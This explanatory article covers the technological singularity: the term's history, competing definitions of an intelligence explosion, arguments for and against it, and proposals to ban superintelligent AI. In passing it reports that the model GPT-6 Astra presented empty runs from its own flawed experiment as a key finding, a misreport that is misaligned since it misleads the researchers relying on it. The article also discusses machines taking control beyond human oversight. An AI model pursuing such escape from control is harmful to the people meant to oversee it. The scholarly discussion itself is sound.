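# The technological singularity, the event horizon comparison and proposals to ban superintelligent AI

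## Where the idea of a singularity comes from

The technological singularity, which most writers shorten to "the Singularity", is a supposed point at which machines more intelligent than people take over the development of technology, so that change outruns human control or foresight. Nobody has shown that this must happen, and the people who expect it disagree about what it would consist of. For decades the idea circulated mostly among mathematicians, computer scientists and science-fiction writers. It has since reached legislatures, because people who think a company may soon build a machine more intelligent than any human have to ask whether governments should ban it and whether they could.

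### The word in mathematics and physics

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function has no value or stops behaving smoothly. The usual example is 1/x. It equals 10 at x = 0.1, 100 at x = 0.01 and 1,000 at x = 0.001, and as x approaches 0 from the negative side, the values fall just as fast towards minus infinity. At x = 0 the function has no value, because no number multiplied by 0 gives 1. The singularity is a feature of the formula rather than of the number line, and 1/x has a value at every other point.

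Physicists borrowed the word for places where their equations fail in a similar way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singularities and Black Holes* (2009) describes a spacetime singularity as a breakdown in the geometrical structure of space and time. According to the same entry, general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, makes such breakdowns unavoidable in some real circumstances. The best-known case is the centre of a black hole, where the theory predicts that matter reaches infinite density. Stephen Hawking, quoted by the Long Now Foundation, wrote that the laws of science and the ability to predict the future would break down there. The event horizon, by contrast, is the boundary around the black hole, some way out from the centre, and nothing inside it can escape, not even light.

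People who borrow the word "singularity" for technology sometimes mean that a quantity grows rapidly towards infinity and sometimes that a theory stops giving answers.

### From von Neumann to Good

The first known use of "singularity" to describe human history is in *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (Ulam, 1958), an obituary that the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam wrote for the American Mathematical Society. Von Neumann, a friend of Ulam's, was a Hungarian-American mathematician who founded game theory and planned some of the first electronic computers. Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs as people knew them could not continue.

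That sentence is the only record of the remark, and it is Ulam's summary. Ulam quotes von Neumann directly in the sentence before it, on the fear that people might one day lose interest in abstract science, but he gives this remark without quotation marks or a date, so the word "singularity" may have been either man's. "Essential singularity" is also a technical term, for something worse than the gap in 1/x. The function e^(1/z), where z is a complex number (one that may include a multiple of the square root of −1), has an essential singularity at z = 0. In any neighbourhood of zero, however small, the function takes every value except 0 infinitely many times, so knowing how close z is to zero does not help to predict the function's value. Both men knew the term well, but it is unknown whether Ulam intended the technical meaning or used "essential" only to mean "fundamental".

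Von Neumann does seem to have had ordinary progress in mind rather than superhuman machines. In *Can We Survive Technology?*, an essay for the magazine *Fortune*, von Neumann (1955) described a crisis that he expected to grow far beyond all earlier patterns by 1980. He attributed it to the limited size of the Earth. Faster technology, he argued, had mostly extended the area that activities covered rather than shortening the time they took, because human reaction times and habits set the pace of most activities. Room was now running out, and nuclear weapons and aircraft had made every country too small to defend. In a later passage, reprinted in the web post *John von Neumann on how to safely progress with technology*, he also blamed the crisis on the speed of progress and its probable further acceleration. The only safeguard he could offer was a long run of small, correct decisions. His assumption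 that human reaction times set the pace would no longer hold if a machine could think faster than people.

*AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments, quotes the computing pioneer Alan Turing, who wrote in 1951 that thinking machines would before long "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should expect them to take control. According to the same timeline, the British mathematician I. J. Good described in 1959 how such machines could design better ones. His widely cited version of the argument, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good called the result of such machines designing better machines an "intelligence explosion".

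Good thought it more probable than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine before 2000. His paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building one early. Most of the rest is a theory of how the brain works. Good also guessed that the first such machine would contain vast artificial neural circuitry, which has held up much better than his predicted date.

### Vinge

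Vernor Vinge (1944–2024) taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University and wrote prize-winning science fiction. He connected Good's machine with Ulam's word, "singularity." In a 2001 interview excerpted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, Vinge recalled first using the phrase "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982.

Vinge put the idea into print in January 1983, in an opinion piece of about 900 words for *Omni*, a magazine of popular science and science fiction. He wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". The image is of the centre of the black hole, not the event horizon around it. He wrote the piece partly because, as a working writer, he could no longer extrapolate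 realistically to an interstellar future. In his view, a story set more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between, to hold technology back enough for the world to stay intelligible.

This piece appeared in January 1983, though some web pages date it ten years later. History of Information's *Vernor Vinge Predicts "The Singularity"*, for instance, gives January 1993, within a few months of Vinge's better-known paper. Vinge lists the piece under January 1983 in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* and calls it his first attempt at the subject in print. Danaylov (2012) reproduced a scan of the magazine page in *When Vernor Vinge Coined the Technological Singularity*.

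The better-known paper is the one that Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, presented to a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute. It begins with a forecast. Within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and shortly after that the human era would end. Vinge saw four ways of getting there:

- Engineers build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
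- Large computer networks, together with the people using them, "wake up" as one superhuman entity.
- The connection between person and computer grows so close that the user counts as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists find ways to improve the human intellect itself.

The first three depend largely on better computer hardware, which had improved steadily for decades, so Vinge based his date on that trend. He knew that enthusiasts had spent the previous thirty years promising thinking machines within the next thirty, so he gave a fixed range instead, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. As of December 2026, four years of that range remained.

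Even a steady hardware trend is weak evidence for a date, though, because estimates of how much computing a brain does vary so widely. Vinge's paper describes a 1992 workshop whose participants disagreed about this. Some thought the largest computers of the day were within a factor of a thousand of a human brain, most expected parity in ten to forty years, and a few suspected that the machines might fall short by a factor of ten billion. The first and last of these estimates differ by a factor of ten million.

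Vinge wrote at length about reaching the singularity by enhancing human intelligence, which he called intelligence amplification. He thought this would probably be easier than pure AI because people already have working minds to build on. He wrote that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get top marks on any written intelligence test. He had also hoped to find that intelligence amplification was safer, but admitted that he had not. The later debate about bans has been almost entirely about pure AI.

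Vinge held that the arrival of minds greater than human ones is what makes the event a Singularity. He thought Ulam's sentence described something lesser. "For me, the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity," he wrote, and without it the world would get only a glut of technical riches that it never properly absorbed. He reasoned by analogy with evolution. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection lets them, while humans can solve many problems thousands of times faster by trying things out in their heads first. A machine that ran the same kind of trial at far higher speed would open a gap as wide as the one between humans and other animals, and the problems it worked on would include making still more intelligent machines, on a still shorter time scale.

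Vinge called a human-like mind that merely runs very fast "weakly superhuman", and doubted that it was the important case. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at enormous speed, would gain any human insight from a thousand years of dog life. A "strongly superhuman" mind would differ from a human one in kind. He conceded that it is hard to say precisely how, which leaves the theory's central term rather vague.

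He was clearer about how he might be wrong. If the Singularity was never going to happen, he expected hardware improvements to begin levelling off in the early 2000s, because nobody would have managed to automate the increasingly complex work of hardware design. People would own some very powerful machines, but none would ever become self-aware. The period would probably look like a golden age, and it would also be the end of progress.

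Vinge's account contains an ambiguity that has caused trouble ever since. He treated superhuman intelligence as the essence of the event, but in a *Wired* interview that Elon University dates to 1995, he explained the name by an effect of that intelligence, saying that things are completely unknowable beyond that point. A reader could accept that superhuman intelligence is coming and still doubt that it would make the future unknowable.

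The idea of banning thinking machines is much older than the current use of the word "singularity". Vinge considered a ban in his 1993 paper but dismissed it because he thought competition would defeat it. His example came from Frank Herbert's novel *Dune* (1965), in which society has outlawed thinking machines after an uprising called the Butlerian Jihad. According to the SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity* entry, the name alludes to Samuel Butler, whose *Erewhon* (1872) foretold the rise of machines.

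The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the idea of a singularity with *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), which forecast human-level AI by 2029 and the Singularity by 2045.

### The terms of the present debate

Vinge wrote about computers that wake up. Lawmakers and engineers now talk about models, and a handful of terms recur whenever they do.

An AI model is a large collection of numbers, called parameters or "weights", that a computer uses to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. During training, a computer sets the parameters by working through an enormous number of examples and repeatedly adjusting them in whatever direction would have made the output slightly better. The developers choose the examples, the design of the model and the measure of "better", but they do not specify what the model will be able to do, and they often find that out only by testing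 it.

Training an AI model takes a great deal of arithmetic, measured in FLOP. One FLOP is a single operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. Ten thousand chips, each running continuously at 10^15 operations a second, perform about 9 × 10^25 FLOP in a hundred days. A model's training compute is the total FLOP used to train it. Regulators like this measure because a company can estimate it before training starts, when nobody knows how capable the model will be. A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which a rule applies.

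A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time, so last year's frontier model may be ordinary now. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Its developer cannot recall copies that people have downloaded, which makes it hard to control how they use the model.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means an AI system about as capable as a person across the full range of intellectual tasks. A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all of them. A program that beats every human at chess but can do nothing else is neither. Good's ultraintelligent machine was a superintelligence by a slightly stricter definition, which required it to outperform humans at every intellectual task. Vinge expected the step from AGI to superintelligence to be short, but people disagree about how long it would take.

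In 1993 a law against superintelligent machines was an idea from fiction. By 2026 leading figures at several of the largest AI companies were saying publicly that the Singularity had begun or was close, so legislators no longer had to rely on a novelist for that claim. Training a frontier model had also come to require so much specialised hardware that few companies could do it. Lawmakers could therefore enforce a ban by regulating specific firms and buildings.

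## Three definitions of the singularity compared

People who argue about the Singularity often mean different things by it. Some may mean that technology speeds up along a predictable curve, others that nobody can forecast anything past a certain point, and others that machines will start designing better machines and leave people far behind. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky separated these claims in *Three Major Singularity Schools*, a 2007 essay for the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and complained that people kept mashing them into "Singularity paste". In his account, each school has a fairly modest core claim and a more ambitious strong claim.

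*An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) lists nine meanings of the term, though Sandberg thought the major groupings were the same three that Yudkowsky had picked out. The list also includes a shift to a new form of organisation, a crisis caused by growing complexity, the point when growth stops speeding up and begins to slow, and progress that becomes literally infinite at a finite date. Few people, if any, believe in infinite progress, but critics sometimes dismiss the whole idea as if everyone did.

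*Singularity Hypotheses* (Eden, Steinhart and colleagues, 2012) treats the singularity as several hypotheses, which is sensible because one can be true while another is false. Its general description of the singularity, "an event or phase" that will radically change human civilisation, covers almost everything on Sandberg's list. It is therefore too broad to settle an argument between people who mean different things by the word.

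### Accelerating change

Kurzweil (2005) defined the singularity by the pace of technological change. In *The Six Epochs*, the first chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, he described a future period in which technology changes so fast, and with such deep effects, that it irreversibly transforms human life. Growth rates stay finite in this account, but the growth curve gets so steep that it looks vertical to anyone with an unenhanced brain.

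He derives this from what he calls the law of accelerating returns. Engineers use each generation of tools to make the next, so better tools arrive sooner. People also invest more in a technology as it becomes more cost-effective, which raises the growth rate. Any single method, such as shrinking the transistors on a chip, eventually reaches its limits. In Sandberg's restatement of the law, switching to a new method keeps growth exponential.

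Kurzweil estimated that the rate of technical innovation was doubling every decade. If each decade is counted at its final rate, the twenty-first century contains 10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. This is about 20,000 years, the figure he gave.

It is hard to say what a "year of progress" is. Computing power is easier to measure, and there the evidence for the law is mixed. In 2005 Kurzweil put the doubling time for the power of information technology at about a year. Kurzweil, in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), reported that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing as when the earlier book came out, and gave a doubling time of about sixteen months. That is enormous growth, and plainly exponential. But if the doubling time went from twelve months to sixteen, the growth rate was not itself growing, as the law requires. (The two figures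 may not measure quite the same thing.)

Kurzweil's measure of the human-level AI that he expects by 2029 is the Turing test, which a computer passes if a judge who converses with it by text cannot tell it from a person. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructed the arithmetic behind his date for the Singularity, 2045:

- All living human brains together perform about 10^26 computations a second.
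- In the early 2030s, $1,000 buys 10^17 computations a second and the world spends about $10^12 a year on computing. Each year's new machines therefore add 10^9 × 10^17 = 10^26, as much as all the brains.
- By the mid-2040s, $1,000 buys 10^26 computations a second, and each year's new machines add a billion times the capacity of all the brains.

Kurzweil put the Singularity at the billionfold mark because he thought the events of the early 2030s would not yet expand human intelligence profoundly enough. AI Impacts found it unclear why that mark should be the one that counts, and the choice does look arbitrary. His date is the year in which the quantity he chose reaches that mark, and a different mark could move it by a decade.

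In his 2005 book, Kurzweil already expected people to merge with their machines. His 2024 book defines the Singularity as that merger, in which nanotechnology connects human brains to virtual neurons in the cloud and multiplies the brains' computing power millions of times. He still held to both of his earlier dates in September 2026, according to the Hungarian news report *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* (ma.hu, 2026).

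The change of wording affects what would make Kurzweil's prediction right. The 2005 wording requires technological change around 2045 to be fast and deep enough to transform human life permanently, whoever does the inventing. The 2024 wording requires people themselves to have joined with the machines. If separate machines did all the inventing and people kept their ordinary brains, the prediction could be right under the 2005 definition but not under the 2024 one.

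### The limit of prediction

Vinge defines the Singularity as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". For this to happen, somebody must build a superhuman mind, and forecasts made with earlier models must then turn out no better than guesses. Nobody could confirm the second condition until some time after the event.

The school that Yudkowsky calls "Event Horizon" makes the strong claim that the future is absolutely unpredictable after a superhuman intelligence arrives. He explains the reasoning with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. To know where Deep Blue will move, a person would have to play chess as well as Deep Blue. By the same logic, to know what a superhuman intelligence will do, a person would have to be at least as intelligent. The school's core claim is only that such a future would be much weirder than most science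 fiction, and different in kind from a future with better gadgets.

Vinge's 1993 paper departs somewhat from the strong claim by making rather vague forecasts about what happens after the Singularity. It suggests that strongly superhuman minds will probably communicate far faster than speech or writing allows, and that pieces of a self could be copied and merged.

Forecasts can also fail without any superhuman mind. Sandberg describes a model by Kay Hamacher in which supply and demand repeatedly reset the price and quantity of a product. For some supply and demand curves, the sequence is chaotic, so a small initial uncertainty grows exponentially and soon makes any forecast unreliable. By Vinge's standard, this would not be a Singularity, because it involves only ordinary buyers and sellers.

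### The intelligence explosion

Good's definition concerns who designs the machines. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so his ultraintelligent machine could do it better than people can. Good wrote that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion and that human intelligence would fall far behind. He added that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

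This definition is met if an AI system designs a more capable successor, the successor does the same, and this continues until machines are far more capable than people. It specifies no speed or date. Yudkowsky's strong version requires the process to be fast, and he compares it to a nuclear chain reaction. Suppose each improvement triggers, on average, k further improvements of similar size. If k is 0.9, a single improvement leads to a total of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 improvements, counting the first, and then the process dies out. If k is above 1, the total keeps growing until it reaches physical limits.

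Good's intelligence explosion requires the machines themselves to become better designers. Kurzweil's law depends only on a weaker loop, in which better technology helps engineers develop still better technology. Sandberg lists this loop separately, as self-improving technology. It has been going on for a long time, and engineers already use computers to design computers.

Later writers have divided the explosion by how much of the work AI takes over. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* describes one driven by AI improvements to software alone, one that also needs better chip technology, and one that needs better chip production as well. Software is likely to be automated first and has the shortest delays. Chip production comes last because new factories take a long time to build.

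### How the definitions support and contradict each other

The three core claims reinforce one another. Accelerating technology would bring smarter-than-human minds sooner. Those minds could then speed up technology further, including the technology of minds. A civilisation would be stranger if its inventions came from these minds rather than from people.

The strong form of accelerating change contradicts both of the other strong claims, as Yudkowsky points out. It holds that technology follows smooth curves, so people can predict fairly precisely when a new technology will arrive. Someone who accepts it might extend a chart of computing power to 2099, past the arrival of superhuman machines. But if superhuman minds make the future unpredictable, nobody can draw the later part of the chart. If there is an intelligence explosion, the later part is wrong, because progress will then run at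 the speed of transistors rather than human neurons.

Kurzweil can answer the second objection, because in his 2005 account self-improving machines keep the curve going when people alone would eventually think too slowly to sustain it. So he and Yudkowsky disagree about whether self-improvement continues the old curve or replaces it with a steeper one, which is hard to settle with data from before the change.

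Kurzweil has moved some way towards Vinge on unpredictability. In 2005 he found it "difficult, although not impossible" to look beyond the event horizon, and thought people could make meaningful statements about life after the Singularity. In the 2024 book he writes that nobody can say with confidence what that life will be like, though he expects the difficulty to be temporary because people will enhance their own minds quickly enough to adapt.

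The prediction limit and the intelligence explosion also conflict, though Yudkowsky does not say so. Anyone who expects a superhuman machine to improve itself until it reaches physical limits is predicting what a superhuman machine will do. Good took a middle position. He was confident that ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones, but he wrote of their methods, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" His position seems about right, and it falls well short of total unpredictability.

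Evidence for one definition is not necessarily evidence for the others. Sandberg reviewed attempts to detect a singularity in historical data on population, economic output and technology, and concluded that such data can probably neither support nor refute the intelligence explosion or the prediction limit. For example, a chart of falling computing prices is evidence about acceleration, but it provides little evidence about whether a machine could redesign itself or whether anyone could foresee the result.

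The date of the singularity also depends on the definition, even for the same course of events. Kurzweil argues in the 2024 book that a machine able to pass a demanding Turing test would already be far beyond the best humans in most fields, and would have to hide its abilities to pass. He expects a machine to pass such a test in 2029. If he is right, Vinge's Singularity could arrive a decade or more before Kurzweil's.

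### Four test cases

Imagined cases show how far apart the definitions are. None of the four below meets all three without some further assumption.

**Superintelligence that arrives over thirty years.** In this case, the best human ability is 100 on some scale, and machines start at 10 and gain 4 points a year, with people doing the design work. The machines pass 100 after about 22 years and reach 130 after thirty. Sandberg calls this kind of case a linear takeover, because nothing accelerates. It might still feel sudden, since people notice differences around the human level more than differences far below it. The case doesn't meet Kurzweil's definition because change is too slow, unless machines that are nearly as able as people speed up everything else. It meets Vinge's definition at the end of the thirty years, if he is right that nobody can outguess a superior mind, because that argument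 depends on the gap in intelligence and not on how long it took to open. No intelligence explosion occurs during the thirty years, though Good would expect one to follow.

**A sudden jump that then levels off.** An AI system goes from below human ability to well above it in a month, and then stops improving. A big enough jump might fit the words of Kurzweil's 2005 definition, but it departs from his smooth curve twice, when ability jumps and when it stops rising. The prediction limit applies, because a superhuman mind now exists. The jump was an intelligence explosion if the machine improved itself, but not if human researchers found one very good idea. Levelling off doesn't rule out an explosion, since even Yudkowsky's strong version ends at physical limits.

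If world output grew 30% a year under human direction, the economy would double about every 2.6 years and be nearly fourteen times as large after ten. At the more familiar 3%, doubling takes about 23 years. Such growth would arguably fit Kurzweil's 2005 definition of the Singularity, but not his 2024 definition of it as a merger. It would not fit Vinge's definition, because it involves no superhuman mind. People would still make the decisions, and existing knowledge of people would still help to forecast them. It would not fit Good's definition either, because people would still direct the design of the machines.

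**A superintelligence whose aims people know.** Suppose its builders have established what it is trying to bring about. They still could not predict its methods, but they could predict much about the outcome, just as a weak chess player cannot predict a champion's moves but can predict who will win. That contradicts the claim that the future is absolutely unpredictable. Good's argument is unaffected, since a machine with known aims can design a better machine as well as any other, and his remark about docility shows that he had controllable machines in mind. The case does not settle whether Kurzweil's definition is met, because it does not specify how fast anything changes.

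| Case | Accelerating change | Prediction limit | Intelligence explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence over thirty years | No, unless the pace picks up | Yes, at the end | Not on the way there |
| Sudden jump that levels off | No, it breaks the curve | Yes | Yes, if the machine caused it |
| Output growing 30% a year under human direction | Yes, on the 2005 wording | No | No |
| Superintelligence with known aims | Undecided | For methods, much less for outcomes | Yes, if Good is right |

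### What people mean by the word now, and what a law would address

Recent usage is loose. Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026) presents the views of six executives, researchers, futurists and philosophers as views on the Singularity, but its headline is about whether AI can be conscious and whether it can be good. None of the three definitions requires an answer to either question. In the article, "Singularity" seems to be a general label for very advanced AI.

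When executives such as Sam Altman and Elon Musk say that the Singularity has begun or is close, the most natural reading is that they mean accelerating change, perhaps driven by the early stages of Good's feedback loop. They can hardly mean the strong form of the prediction limit if they also forecast what AI will do in the years after the Singularity.

A law against superintelligence would address something narrower, which Sandberg lists separately as the emergence of superintelligence. He takes this definition from the Singularity Institute (later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute). Superintelligence is the cause in Vinge's definition and the starting point of Good's argument, but this definition does not specify growth rates, predictability or what the machine does next. Such a law would not restrict an economy growing at 30% a year, provided that nobody built a superintelligence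 to run it. It would forbid a superintelligence whether it took thirty years to build or appeared in a month. It would also forbid one with known aims unless legislators wrote in an exception, which people who fear the Singularity mainly because it is unpredictable might want.

To stop an intelligence explosion before any machine became superintelligent, legislators would also have to restrict the use of AI systems to do the research that produces their successors. If a law defined superintelligence as a kind of AI system, Kurzweil's route might require a court to decide whether the definition covered a person who did most of their thinking in the cloud.

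## The intelligence explosion argument and its critics

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion takes up only a few sentences of a long paper. In steps, it runs like this:

1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine, one that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine can design better machines than people can, including machines better than itself.
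4. Each of those machines can do the same in turn.
5. So there will be an intelligence explosion, and machines will leave human intelligence far behind.

If people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, it follows that the machine can design something better than itself. It is no better than the best machine people can design, and because it is a better designer than people are, it can go beyond that limit.

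The gap in the argument is between the fourth and fifth steps. Good gave a reason to think that each machine would be better than the last, but no reason to think it would be much better. The sequence 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on rises forever without reaching 2, and machines that improved in that way would hardly produce an explosion. Good also assumed that somebody would want the later machines and would let the earlier ones build them.

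### Chalmers's version

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, rebuilt the argument so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say where it fails. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Chalmers also calls this superintelligence, though the mouse comparison sets a higher bar than most definitions do. His argument is:

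1. Somebody will build AI within centuries.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow within decades.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow within decades.
4. So AI++ will arrive within centuries, give or take an extra one.

Chalmers attaches the condition "absent defeaters" to every line of his argument. His time limits are loose, so he could be right even if Kurzweil's dates are badly wrong. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, who heard Chalmers present the argument in a talk, complained on the website of the IEET, a technology think tank, that Chalmers refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++. The published paper defines them, though loosely.

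A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using an ability they have to create other intelligent systems. Examples include nuclear war, an energy shortage, and an AI+ that prefers not to build a successor. A successful ban would also be a defeater and would not refute the argument. Chalmers thought that a lack of motivation or active prevention was most likely to stop an explosion, though he doubted that prevention could work indefinitely. The definition is deliberately narrow, because the conclusion would be trivially true if a defeater were anything that prevented superintelligence. Prinz (2013) objected that human life may end long before any singularity, which Chalmers could accept without giving up a premise.

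The second premise depends on how people make the first AI. Chalmers argues that they will use an extendible method, one that they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Human reproduction is not extendible, since it makes human-level minds every day but nobody knows how to improve it to produce geniuses. Brain emulation is not extendible either. It simulates a brain on a computer in enough detail to behave roughly as the brain does, and a more accurate emulation is just a closer copy of the same mind. Machine learning looks extendible because developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer.

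For the third premise, Chalmers relies on what he calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the one that designed it, intelligence grows more than a hundredfold after 49 generations. But if the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21%.

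Gains can also shrink slowly enough that intelligence has no ceiling, yet still be too slow to matter. If successive generations gain 10%, then a half of 10%, a third of 10%, a quarter of 10% and so on, intelligence eventually passes any level, but it only about doubles in a thousand generations. A hundredfold gain would take roughly 6 × 10^19 generations.

### Whether AI reaches the human level

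Chalmers gave two main arguments for the first premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, so people will eventually be able to emulate it, and the emulation will be AI. The second is that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so people, who have some foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. He later gave the second argument a lesser role, partly because of a selection effect. Any species able to consider this argument will find that evolution produced its intelligence, even if that took extraordinary luck.

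The older objections are that no machine could think as humans do. J. R. Lucas and Roger Penrose argued that human thought goes beyond anything a computer can do, and Chalmers replied that engineers could then build a machine that uses whatever non-computational processes the brain uses. John Searle and Ned Block argued that even a perfect emulation might have no mind. Chalmers set this aside by measuring intelligence purely by behaviour, since a system that produces apparently superintelligent work will transform the world whether or not it understands anything.

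Developers have made more progress with machine learning than with brain emulation. In 2010 Chalmers thought that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms, and said he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades. Sixteen years later, researchers can test the first premise.

In November 2026 the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*) noted the announcement of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The proof was produced through Anthropic's model Claude and written in the language of the proof-checking program Lean. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that these two versions of the same model solved two open problems in black hole physics during testing and took 30 hours to turn the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer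 can check.

Everyday research work has proved harder, as the research group Epoch AI found when it tested models on its own work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and graded the results by the standard they expect of colleagues. The two leading models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task if an employee had submitted it. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six newer and older models met the employee standard, not even the two that led Epoch's general index of AI capabilities.

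In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about those models' abilities. Good wrote in 1965 that machines were better at fast, accurate routine calculation and people were better at imagination. GPT-6 Astra does not fit that division very well, because it sets records on mathematics benchmarks but overlooked a fault in its own experiment.

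How close this is to human level depends on which people are the standard. Chalmers asked only for the intelligence of an average person, who would also fail most of Epoch's tasks. By that standard, the first premise looks close to true. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, published in his newsletter One Useful Thing, Ethan Mollick set the bar at the level of most human experts on most intellectual tasks done on a computer, and judged Fable 5.2 "almost" there. His definition leaves out physical work, dealing with other people and most actual jobs. Still, anyone who denies the first premise now has to believe that progress will stop just short of human level, and there is little sign of that.

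### Getting past the human level

AI could stall at the human level, perhaps because human intelligence is at or near the maximum. Chalmers thought it would be surprising if evolution had recently hit an upper limit. A better reason to expect a stall is that today's models learn largely from what people have written. A system that learns by imitating people might stop improving once it matched the best of them, because it would have nothing better to copy.

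This has not happened in mathematics. A proof checker can grade an answer that no human has written, so a model can learn from its own attempts as well as from human examples. Judgement is harder to improve this way because no program can reliably grade a research plan. This may be part of why Hong and colleagues found the models better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding, than at open-ended ones.

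The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that no method can be extended forever. Chalmers answered 26 commentaries on his paper in *The Singularity: A Reply*, where he pointed out that the second premise requires only a small extension, from the human level to just above it. He expected later systems to find new methods. The mathematical results suggest that the second premise is already true for some abilities, but it is not yet true for intelligence as a whole.

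### Whether the gains keep coming

Chalmers supported the proportionality thesis with the example of Alan Turing. He suggested that the difference in design ability between Turing and an average human was relatively small, but that Turing designed a computer while the average human designs nothing of importance.

The philosopher David Thorstad (2024) showed in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that this is thin evidence. It is a single observation from the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made, but the thesis has to hold over a long series of improvements. The example also mixes up intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers.

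Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but he questions the growth that is supposed to follow, which he considers an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence. He compares research to fishing in a pond without putting anything back. The easy fish go first, and each later catch takes longer. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s. Transistor counts kept doubling about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but only because spending rose enough to make up for an eighteenfold fall in research productivity. Thorstad argues that these diminishing returns come from the problems rather than the researchers, so they will persist even if machines replace the researchers.

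His next concern is bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the remaining tenth takes as long as before, the process gets only ten times faster. AI research depends on chips, and chips depend on mines, factories and power stations, which nobody can speed up a thousandfold overnight. Physics also limits how small transistors can get, and the smallest are already only about ten times as wide as an atom.

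Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. Chips went from 3,500 transistors in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many, but few people would say that computers became that much more intelligent. In chess and Go, exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength.

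The Elo example is weaker than it looks because Elo is a logarithmic scale. Every extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by ten, so linear growth in rating is exponential growth in odds. It is not obvious which of the two better reflects intelligence. Chalmers had warned that his argument could succeed on one measure of intelligence and fail on a rescaled one, and the same warning applies to his critics' arguments.

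Thorstad challenged his opponents to supply a measure that does grow exponentially. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, published one in 2025. It estimated how long people take to do the software tasks that a model can complete half the time, and found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. But developers also increased computing power exponentially over those years, so the trend does not show that the gains would continue without further increases in computing power.

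A better answer to Thorstad is that although ideas do get harder to find, an intelligence explosion also increases the supply of researchers, because each advance produces more and better artificial ones. Thorstad cites Tom Davidson as conceding that research productivity falls, but Davidson built that decline into his 2021 analysis of economic growth and still concluded that AI could plausibly make growth explosive. The outcome then depends on whether research effort grows faster than the difficulty of the problems. That has to be measured, and the fishing comparison cannot settle it. Physical limits do not settle it either, because growth that must eventually end could still end far above the human level.

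The objection that bottlenecks would limit an intelligence explosion is harder to dismiss. A tenfold speed-up would still fit a decade of research into a year, which is enough to worry a government, but it is far less than the almost unlimited growth some enthusiasts expect.

The AI researcher Toby Walsh made several objections in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2017). He used Vinge's example of the dog to argue that thinking faster is different from thinking better. He saw no reason why human-level intelligence would be a tipping point, and he distinguished the ability to do a task from the ability to improve at it. He also pointed out that some problems grow exponentially harder with size. If each extra item doubles the work, a machine a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more items. This limit applies to exact solutions to certain problems, but engineers usually settle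 for good approximations, and nobody has shown that designing a better AI is a problem of this kind.

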